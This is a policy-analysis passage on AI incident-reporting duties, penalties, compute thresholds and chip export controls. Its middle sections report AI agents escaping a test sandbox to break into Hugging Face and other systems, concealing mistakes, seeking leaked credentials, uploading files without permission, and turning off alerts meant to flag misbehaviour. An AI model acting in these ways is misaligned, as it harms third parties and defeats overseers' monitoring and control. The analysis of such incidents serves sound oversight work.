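A developer that expects a report to cost it $20m would therefore report under SB 53 only if it was almost certain that the incident would be discovered anyway. The maximum European fine looks far more effective, but the Commission can impose a smaller one. If the developer expected a fine of $60m, a tenth of the maximum, it would report the same incident only if discovery was at least 25 per cent likely.

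The formula leaves out several things that affect the choice. One is everything apart from the fine that happens to a company caught hiding an incident, such as lost customers, angry investors and lawsuits for deception. Call the cost of all this S. Another is doubt about whether the law covers the incident at all. If q is the chance that it does, the developer reports when

R ≤ (qN + S)p/(1 − p).

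If R is $20m and the detection probability is one half, qN and S must total at least $20m. Even if the duty certainly applies, SB 53's fine supplies only $1m, so S must supply the other $19m. New York's higher maximum for repeat violations would reduce that to $17m. Under either law, the size of the fine therefore matters little compared with what customers, investors and courts do to a company that hid something. S may well be large for a famous company. Uber paid $148m in a settlement after concealing its breach, although it might have owed some of that for the breach itself.

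A developer that fails to report, makes a misleading statement and breaks its own published safety framework may have committed three violations, with a combined maximum penalty of $3m. But the formula treats the detection probability as fixed. If a developer can spend money to hide the incident, the penalty needed to make it report is larger, as the concealment example showed.

Reporting can also benefit the company. If it discloses an incident before others do, it can describe its repairs along with the damage, and it may get help from the authorities. If these benefits outweigh the drawbacks, R is negative and the company would report without any penalty, although it would probably choose which incidents to report.

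### A break-in that may not have been reportable

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity and confined the models to a *sandbox*, a computing environment that is supposed to have no connection to the internet. The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model the company had used only internally.

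Arnold and Llerena doubt that OpenAI had to report this. Nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. They take its conditions in turn:

- The models may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and the public facts did not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
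- The incident happened during a test, but OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking skills in a controlled environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. This condition is arguably met.
- It is hardest to show that the incident demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. More capable hacking makes a catastrophe easier to bring about, but so do most other improvements in AI.

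All three conditions must hold at once. If a company's lawyer thought each was 60 per cent likely and independent of the others, she would put the chance of all three holding at only 22 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). With q at 0.22, SB 53's maximum fine is worth $220,000 in the formula.

According to Pho, California considered the incident to fall below the reporting threshold, so OpenAI could have stayed silent without evading the law. A larger fine cannot produce a report where the law clearly doesn't apply. It might in doubtful cases, because a company facing a $600m fine and a 22 per cent chance that the duty applied would still have an expected fine of about $130m. But companies would then also report many other doubtful events, which carries the danger that Takáts described for banks.

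The condition about catastrophic risk also gets the order wrong by requiring a conclusion about risk before anyone has to report. Whether an incident shows greater risk often depends on details that only an investigation can establish, and as Arnold and Llerena note, incident reports are supposed to supply those details.

They find a related problem in duties that begin with a risk assessment. If a company has to report only what it finds in its assessments, and the law sets no minimum for them, it can avoid reporting by doing fewer assessments or doing them less thoroughly. SB 53 comes close to this. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The developer can't ignore the subject entirely, because it must publish a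 framework explaining how it assesses such risks and can be fined for breaking it. But it writes the framework itself, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise little.

A minimum testing requirement would address this better than a heavier penalty for failing to report, as it would for the firm that prefers not to know.

Arnold and Llerena propose that reporting should depend on what would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Their candidates are unexpected events, signs of advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security, and they would let an agency adjust the list as it learned more. The aim is sensible, but people could dispute what counts as "unexpected". A trigger that describes what the model did, such as entering another organisation's systems without permission, would be easier to apply on the first day, when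 a company knows what happened but hasn't yet worked out what it means.

They also suggest that a company file a simple notice first, then a full report once it has dealt with the incident. This would help with late corrections, because a short notice leaves less to correct than a complete account written within 72 hours.

Arnold and Llerena also want states to share reports with legislatures, federal agencies and allied governments, which may work against their other proposals. They argue that information held by a single office does little good, and they criticise some state laws for restricting sharing, noting that a report could sit unused in a state agency in Illinois. But any additional recipient may open an investigation. Arnold and Llerena call for confidentiality and suggest that companies could anonymise and combine their reports. These measures would protect trade secrets, but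 anonymity would not help much with an incident as recognisable as the attack on Hugging Face. In such cases, a company would probably want a rule on how prosecutors could use its report.

### OpenAI's disclosures and California's lawsuit

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control of the models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI was therefore deciding whether to admit its part in an event that the victim had already made public and was investigating. Almost any company would confess when detection is nearly certain, so this disclosure is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about an incident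 that nobody else had noticed.

The legal consequences began within two weeks, when fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that six of the subpoena's sixteen requests repeat the letter almost word for word, and that Alabama also asked for the names of employees who had raised safety concerns.

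That request could discourage reporting inside the company. Investigators have good reason to want the names, since those employees may be the best witnesses. But an engineer who is unsure whether she has seen a real problem may not raise it in writing if doing so puts her on a list for a state investigation. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation for warning of catastrophic danger, but they could still have to serve as witnesses.

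On 4 September, an outside group led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI had not disclosed the posts. The next day, it acknowledged that it had kept quiet about an episode in which its agents had written to outside websites, and it promised rules for disclosing such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had just learned how easily outsiders could find such behaviour, so its promise is hard to attribute to candour alone.

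OpenAI published the rules on 16 September, together with six incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how the process works:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case to the company's safety and alignment teams.
2. The teams decide whether the case is ready for disclosure, needs a minor investigation or needs a larger one.
3. OpenAI publishes a case that is ready within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, which will usually be complex cases involving third parties, take longer.
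4. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can take the matter to senior leadership.

The first two tracks are roughly as fast as SB 53's 15-day deadline, which usually spans about 11 business days, and they cover much more. In the six incidents, models concealed mistakes, looked for leaked credentials, uploaded files to public websites without asking, or passed messages between training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. None of the incidents seems to have injured anyone, so a duty to report them under SB 53 could arise only through the doubtful fourth category. The public can also read these reports but cannot request those filed under SB 53.

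The framework is weakest for the incidents that matter most. A break-in at another company would normally go onto the slow track, which has no comparable deadline, and OpenAI says legal and security obligations may delay the details. No authority can fine OpenAI for missing its own deadlines, although a broken public promise could be cited in a deception lawsuit. One of the six reports also covered old uploads, from October 2025 and January 2026, though it isn't clear when OpenAI found out about them.

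California served its own subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. In the release, Attorney General Rob Bonta said that developers have a duty to make sure their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing, and that the law can and should hold them accountable if they fail. OpenAI almost certainly knew that its answers might be used against it.

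On 16 November Bonta sued. His complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its tests, and that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face it missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. It also states that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

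In another incident, in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). Such an incident is a good test of a reporting law because the victim is a foreign government, which the developer has no duty to inform under California's SB 53. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but not to the people whose systems a model entered.

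The complaint also alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the accusation as one of repeated obstruction. The state argues that the full scale of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

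OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, Myrow reports. Its spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court had ruled on either side's claims when the suit was filed.

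The suit's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance. Both come from general laws that long predate SB 53, so California can sue a developer over an incident even if the developer had no duty to report it. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). A court might count violations very differently, for instance by the number of people OpenAI misled. But the other remedies are probably the greater threat. The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes in how the company develops and tests its models.

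### Whether the threat of prosecution silenced OpenAI

The lawsuit gives other developers a reason to disclose less. OpenAI supplied the figure of 80 that soon appeared in the state's complaint and in Bonta's public statements. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cited two of the company's publications: an admission that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

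In July, Arnold and Llerena had warned that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The suit is consistent with that warning but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI was also responsible for what it called its most severe incident of this kind, and prosecutors could have chosen the company for that reason alone.

The complaint also treats silence as an offence, since it accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and withholding details from investigators. A suit like this therefore raises both R and S, the extra cost of being caught hiding something. It makes disclosure more attractive only if

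(increase in S) × p > (increase in R) × (1 − p).

For an incident with an 80 per cent chance of discovery, S has to rise by a quarter as much as R. With a 20 per cent chance, S has to rise by four times as much as R. The same lawsuit can therefore encourage companies to disclose incidents that victims or journalists are likely to find, and discourage them from disclosing those that stay inside the company.

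However, OpenAI still made disclosures after the subpoena. On 20 October, about three weeks later, it disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened or turned off alerts in a system meant to flag misbehaving models. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company admitted it had no satisfying explanation. (The Associated Press dates the disclosure to early October.) The company listed no outside victims, so no victim was likely to reveal the incident. The incident was also embarrassing, because developers rely on monitoring to catch other problems. The research report on supervision followed about a month later, when the state had already been investigating for weeks.

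This is better evidence of willingness to disclose than the admission in July, but there are other explanations. The state might have obtained the same facts through its subpoena, which would have raised the probability of detection. Current and former OpenAI employees had been warning publicly about loss of control, and one of them might have revealed the facts. OpenAI had also just promised to publish cases of this kind, and if it had stayed silent, the state could have added the broken promise to its complaint. OpenAI may also have disclosed less than it would have without the subpoena, since nobody outside the company knows how many unfavourable findings it withheld.

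Both sides' accounts could be largely true. A company can regularly publish unflattering blog posts while resisting requests for the logs behind them. In a blog post it chooses the incident, the level of detail and the wording, whereas a full answer to a subpoena gives prosecutors the records they need to write their own account. Companies did something similar when they announced data breaches on time but let their lawyers restrict the forensic reports.

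One company's conduct over a few months cannot show a trend in either direction. To find one, researchers would need to know when OpenAI discovered each incident, how serious it was, and when, if ever, the company disclosed it. They could then compare the share of incidents disclosed, and how long disclosure took, before and after the subpoena and the suit. The list of 80 incidents would be a good start. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit might produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. If so, the suit will have produced information that the reporting law did not, though the public may see little of it if the parties settle before trial.

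### Other developers

By 18 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed hacks by their models, as The Business Times noted, but not all in the same way. Google said it had told the authorities and made sure the three companies Gemini broke into knew, but the public learned of the break-ins only when a newspaper had the story. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic had disclosed several cases of models acting against their developer's intentions.

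Google's approach would satisfy many reporting systems, because the authorities and the victims knew what had happened. It is also less risky for the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google's models misbehave less often than OpenAI's or Google publishes fewer cases, which is the usual problem with counting reports. If customers and prosecutors judge developers by the number of published incidents, the company that publishes the most will look the most dangerous.

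That comparison may influence the industry more than any fine. The suit names only OpenAI, so its rivals can watch what happens without facing the consequences. If the court orders OpenAI to change its testing practices, other developers may improve theirs to avoid a similar order, or they may conclude that OpenAI told the state too much. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records on Hugging Face, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry covering the whole industry, according to Myrow. An industry-wide inquiry is fairer to the company that reports first, because its rivals have to answer questions too.

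### California's training-data law

Another Californian law, AB 2013, shows how a disclosure duty can conflict with private lawsuits. Since 1 January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that the duty covers systems released since January 2022 and that the summary must address twelve categories of information, including whether the data contain copyrighted material.

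A detailed answer could help an author or publisher sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. AB 2013 doesn't set a penalty of its own, so a developer with something to hide has a large R and a small N. It therefore has a strong incentive to write a summary that is true but too vague to help a plaintiff, and the words "high-level summary" leave room for that.

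The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for or against it. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025 to block the law. According to a commentary by Sokhansanj, xAI argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and unconstitutionally compels speech, so its stated objection is mostly about competitors, not copyright owners. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue and posted their summaries, although nobody had enforced the law at the time. Their compliance suggests that even a weak duty can lead developers to publish a document. Researchers could find out whether fear of lawsuits made the documents less informative only by comparing them with the actual training data.

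### European fines for incomplete answers

The European Commission has stronger powers than California for handling disputes like the one over OpenAI's subpoenas. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and to test the models itself. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can bring the same maximum fine as a failure to report, which is $600m for the hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion.

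It is less certain that the European rules would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The Code of Practice covers incidents that injure nobody, since it requires an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the Act's duties apply to models put on the European market, and the attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had kept internal. Arnold and Llerena argue that American state laws have a similar gap in practice, and they want transparency rules to focus more on models that companies use internally before release.

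The size of the European fine could also discourage developers from investigating incidents, as the models predict, because the Commission can punish negligence as well as deliberate deceit. If an honest answer had even a 5 per cent chance of drawing a $600m fine for negligence, its expected cost would be $30m. The actual risk should be much lower, since the Commission must take the gravity of the fault into account, but a developer that feared a fine would still have a reason to learn less. The Act limits this effect by requiring developers of the most powerful models to test them and assess their risks whether or not there has been an incident, so a developer that avoids looking also breaks the law.

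## Compute disclosure: thresholds, chip controls and outside verification

AI developers' incident-reporting duties begin at a computing threshold. A developer knows how much compute it has used, while outsiders usually have to estimate it. A company that doesn't want to report its incidents may therefore find it easier to stay below the threshold, or to keep quiet about having crossed it, than to hide each incident.

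### Why laws count operations

Legislators want to cover the most dangerous models but can't list every dangerous ability in advance. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that legislators use training compute as a stand-in because models trained with more of it tend to perform better. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds practical reasons: compute is easy to measure and detect, governments can deny people access to it, and only a few companies make the chips.

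For a typical language model, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) favour compute because it combines size and data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, though they call it an "imperfect proxy". That convenience belongs to the developer, and an authority that wants to check the estimate gains little from it.

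| Rule | Threshold | What the developer must disclose about compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | An estimate and the method behind it |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Nothing |
| US executive order, 2023–2025 | 10²⁶ | That it was training such a model, and any very large computing clusters it owned |

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers can see the threshold coming because they set aside compute long before training begins, according to the passage of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notice must contain the compute estimate and the method used to produce it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that the Commission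 can also exempt a model above the threshold or cover one below it. A developer that stops at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, therefore can't be sure of avoiding the rules.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is more precise. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model with its release date, languages, intended uses and a few other details, but not its compute. A developer therefore decides privately whether its model has crossed the threshold, and needn't publish the figure that would let anyone else check. SB 53 also requires developers to report incidents involving frontier models, but only encourages them to report incidents involving smaller models.

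### The federal duty that ended

The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a second requirement, that owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second report each cluster's location and computing power. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. The government would therefore have known which sites could train a frontier model quickly, even if a developer had not reported its model.

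The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Pistillo and Villalobos report that no publicly known model had crossed the threshold by the end of 2024. The order thus ended too early to show whether developers would have reported honestly.

### Lawful ways to stay out of scope

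A developer that had planned to train just above the threshold loses little by training just below it. By the formula, a run that would exceed 10²⁶ operations by 5 per cent falls below the threshold if the developer leaves out about 5 per cent of the data, which makes the model barely worse. A developer that had planned to use ten times the threshold would have to give up far more. If developers are deliberately avoiding a threshold, models should therefore cluster just below it, like the French firms that reported 49 employees.

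A developer can also move computation from training to use. A model may give better answers if it reasons for longer, or tries a problem many times and picks the best attempt. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that none of the main threshold regimes counts this computation. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that computation during use could break the whole threshold approach, but adds that many current techniques stop yielding gains beyond some point. A weak model given 100,000 times its normal computation may not be able to use most of it.

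This route also adds a cost to each use. Suppose a developer saves $50 million by training a smaller model but must spend an extra dollar per task to match the larger one. It loses money after 50 million tasks. A popular chatbot might reach that number within days, while a model that only the company's researchers use might never reach it. Shifting computation from training to use therefore suits internal models best, and outsiders know least about those models.

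Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ operations for models adapted to benefit from heavy computation during use. That would cover the models he worries about, but would also apply to many smaller developers.

The third route is to divide the work, so that one company trains a model and another develops it further, or a large model teaches a smaller one. SB 53 counts the compute used for any fine-tuning or other significant modification that a developer makes to an earlier model. It also combines the revenue of affiliated companies to determine whether a developer is large, but has no express rule for combining their compute. The EU guidelines go further on smaller models derived from a larger one, counting the original model's compute towards theirs, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*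 (2025).

Pistillo and Villalobos would close such gaps by adjusting a model's compute for the savings from each technique. They concede that the estimates of these savings come from experiments not designed to measure them. The adjustments would also make the threshold harder to calculate, and ease of calculation was one of the main reasons for using compute.

No published study seems to have tested whether developers keep training compute just below a threshold. Such a study would be hard to do, because Pistillo and Villalobos found only about 20 models above even the European threshold at the end of 2024, while the French researchers had thousands of firms. Errors in outsiders' estimates would also blur any cluster. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model trained with 0.95 × 10²⁶ operations could be estimated at anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.9 × 10²⁶.

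### Why GPT-5 used less compute

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to commercial reasons. New methods of *post-training*, the training that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text, had become a cheaper way to improve models. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training. Applying the new methods to a larger model would have taken time, and OpenAI was under pressure from rivals whose models were better at writing code.

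Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a similar account, but it quotes an Epoch AI analyst, so it isn't independent support. The dates are better evidence. When GPT-5 came out, the federal duty had ended and SB 53 wasn't yet law, so OpenAI had no American threshold in force to avoid. The company could have been preparing for the Californian bill, but that seems a weak reason to hold back its main product while competing with other developers.

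A low figure is therefore not proof of avoidance or of a smaller effort. Epoch AI counted only the final training run, and thinks the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably higher once experiments are included. It roughly estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI had to infer this because developers publish so little. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score the largest developers, found that training compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. The average overall transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. European law may not have made compute figures more available to the public, since developers send their estimates to the Commission.

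### Heavy penalties and smuggled chips

US chip export controls are the nearest test of severe punishment in this field. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. These rules are bans rather than reporting duties, but they also depend on honest information, because sellers and buyers must state who will receive the chips and where.

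Many chips have reached China despite US export controls. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The wide range shows how uncertain the scale of smuggling is. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring.

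Official figures come mainly from prosecutions, so they cover only what investigators have found. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million in exports and attempted exports. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The indictment alleges that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers.

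Heavier maximum penalties can't explain why the cases have become larger, because the current maximum dates from a 2018 law. But since then the government has widened the ban, which turned previously legal sales into violations, and demand for AI chips has soared. The number of prosecutions doesn't show how much smuggling has grown, since there may simply be more investigators. If a broker stands to make $5 million on a shipment and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the maximum fine for one violation has an expected cost of only $100,000. Prison and the loss of the goods must therefore provide most of the deterrence, and a higher price for the chips raises his profit without lengthening the sentence.

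The evidence therefore suggests that smuggling depends more on the value of the chips and the breadth of the ban than on the severity of punishment, although no study has separated these factors. It also doesn't show that severe penalties failed, because smuggling might have been much worse without them. On the day the Justice Department announced the Texas case, Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell one of the chips involved, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. This change could help test whether profit drives smuggling. If it does, H200 smuggling should shrink wherever customers can buy the chips legally, even if the penalty stays the same.

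Chinese companies have also had the lawful alternative of renting chips in another country's data centres. The controls have mainly covered shipments of chips, and a company that uses chips over the internet imports nothing. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. Renting is a clear case of avoidance, and heavier penalties for smuggling would, if anything, make renting more attractive.

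### Would developers cheat?

Two proposals from 2024 differ on how tempting it would be for developers to deceive a regulator. *Certified Safe* would require developers to get official approval before training or releasing a powerful model. It rates secret training above the threshold as a "shallow" problem, because few data centres can handle such a run, the government could inspect them, and cloud companies could check who their customers are. It also argues that developers would be too dependent on the regulator to cheat. A company caught deceiving the regulator would risk delays to its next approval and, because frontier models are soon out of date, could quickly fall behind.

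The argument about dependence is plausible but overstated. *Certified Safe* itself describes how Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices to cheat emissions tests. Volkswagen did this even though it needed approval for its future models. If managers think nobody will find out, the prospect of losing future approvals may not stop them.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose a milder scheme in which developers would enter each powerful model in a government register before release but wouldn't need permission to release it. The entry would state, among other things, how much compute they had used. McKernon and colleagues think that developers have "meaningful incentives to avoid reporting", since it takes time and may invite further regulation. They propose fining unregistered developers a percentage of their annual turnover, and requiring business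 customers to check that a model is registered before using it, so that unregistered developers would also lose sales.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because only one of the two regulators would issue licences. A developer that needs a licence has much to lose if the regulator stops trusting it, while one that only has to file a form risks a fine and perhaps some customers. American states have since chosen disclosure without licences, so developers there largely lack the dependence on the regulator that *Certified Safe* assumes. *Certified Safe* also relied on reports about computing clusters, which ended when the executive order did.

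Events better support another of the paper's judgements, that the secret use of unapproved models inside a company is a "deep" problem. The attack on Hugging Face, carried out mostly by an OpenAI research model, shows that a model can do damage before any customer has seen it, although OpenAI needed no approval for this model and so wasn't hiding an illegal one. Customers who check the register can't detect a model that isn't for sale.

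Illinois will have its own simple register from January 2027. METR explains that a large developer will need a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state, and will face a penalty of up to $1,000 a day if it has none or files false information. Over a year, that is at most $365,000, or less than 0.002 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion. If the law works, it will probably be because developers don't want to operate illegally in a large state.

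### Checks that don't rely on the developer

Third-party reports made it harder for Ecuadorian firms to hide revenue, and cloud companies could provide similar reports on AI developers. They rent out the chips, so they know which customers are running very large jobs. Ansari cites proposals to require them to verify their customers' identities, keep records and report large training runs. This should work best for training, where a few identifiable customers book thousands of chips for months. Monitoring the use of trained models is much harder because it involves a great many small, often automated requests, and it would intrude on users' privacy.

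Cloud companies are also less independent than an Ecuadorian firm's customers. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has one in Anthropic. The rules would therefore need a penalty for false reports by cloud companies and some way to compare their reports with another record.

A chip registry could supply that record. If sellers had to report who bought each advanced chip, the government could work out which companies were able to cross a threshold. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed during training. A company with 10,000 chips would then need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and one with 100,000 would need about 29. A company with 1,000 would need nearly eight years, so the government could safely ignore it unless it rented more. The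 government could use the registry to identify which companies to question, but not to learn what they had used the chips for.

Location checks would help keep such a registry accurate. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. A delay can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported chips. Such checks could reveal a smuggled chip, unless someone had extracted its key, but they couldn't show who was renting a chip that had stayed in its approved location.

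Ansari rates 20 ways of governing how people use AI models after training, and finds that 15 use technology already in commercial use. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, since a second rater checked only seven. They also measure whether the technology exists, which is an easier standard to meet than resisting a determined opponent. Ansari considers none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

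### Counting money as well as operations

A legislature can also base duties on something that leaves more evidence outside the company, such as spending. The FRONTIER bill, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties, would add a spending test. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents within 72 hours, whatever its revenue. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The heaviest duties would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

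Spending is harder to disguise than compute, because suppliers, banks and investors also have records of it. The bill would count the money regardless of how the company's accountants classified it. The spending test would also have captured OpenAI's growing effort in 2025, when the compute behind its main model apparently fell. But spending would only determine how many duties a frontier developer had. A company that kept every model below 10²⁶ operations would be outside the law, however much it spent. The federal office that receives the reports would have no power under the bill to demand documents, and the bill would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

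SB 53 addresses the same problem more slowly. Every year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. If the department takes that instruction seriously, it will have to ask why developers don't have to disclose their compute.

### Monitoring between states

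Governments that agreed to limit their AI development would have no higher authority to inspect them, so each would have to let its rivals inspect it. Coe and Vaynman explain why states seldom accept this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that nobody is cheating, but the same monitoring can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. If detecting cheating takes more monitoring than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would gain from spending less on weapons. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

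An example with invented figures shows how their argument applies to penalties. Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating on an agreement and loses 40 if caught. Monitoring deters cheating only if the chance of detection is at least 25 per cent. If inspections that thorough would reveal secrets worth 8, and the agreement saves the state only 5, it will refuse to sign. If the loss from getting caught rises to 100, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough, and the state can accept the agreement if the lighter inspections reveal secrets worth only 3. In this example, a heavier penalty makes monitoring more acceptable because less of it is needed.

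It is hard to make the penalty believable. A rival has to carry out the punishment, often harms itself by doing so, and may be reluctant to act based only on a brief inspection. A state that intends to comply also has to worry about false accusations, which do more harm as the punishment grows. Iraq suffered years of severe sanctions and still didn't give a full and timely account of its weapons.

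Data centres present the same conflict, though Coe and Vaynman weren't writing about AI. To check what a rival is training, inspectors might need access to software and records that also reveal its military work. A chip count reveals less, though a list of where a country keeps its AI chips would still help an enemy plan an attack. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missile launchers that each could count by satellite, without entering the other's territory. Large data centres are also visible from above, and their power supply gives some idea of their capacity, but satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.
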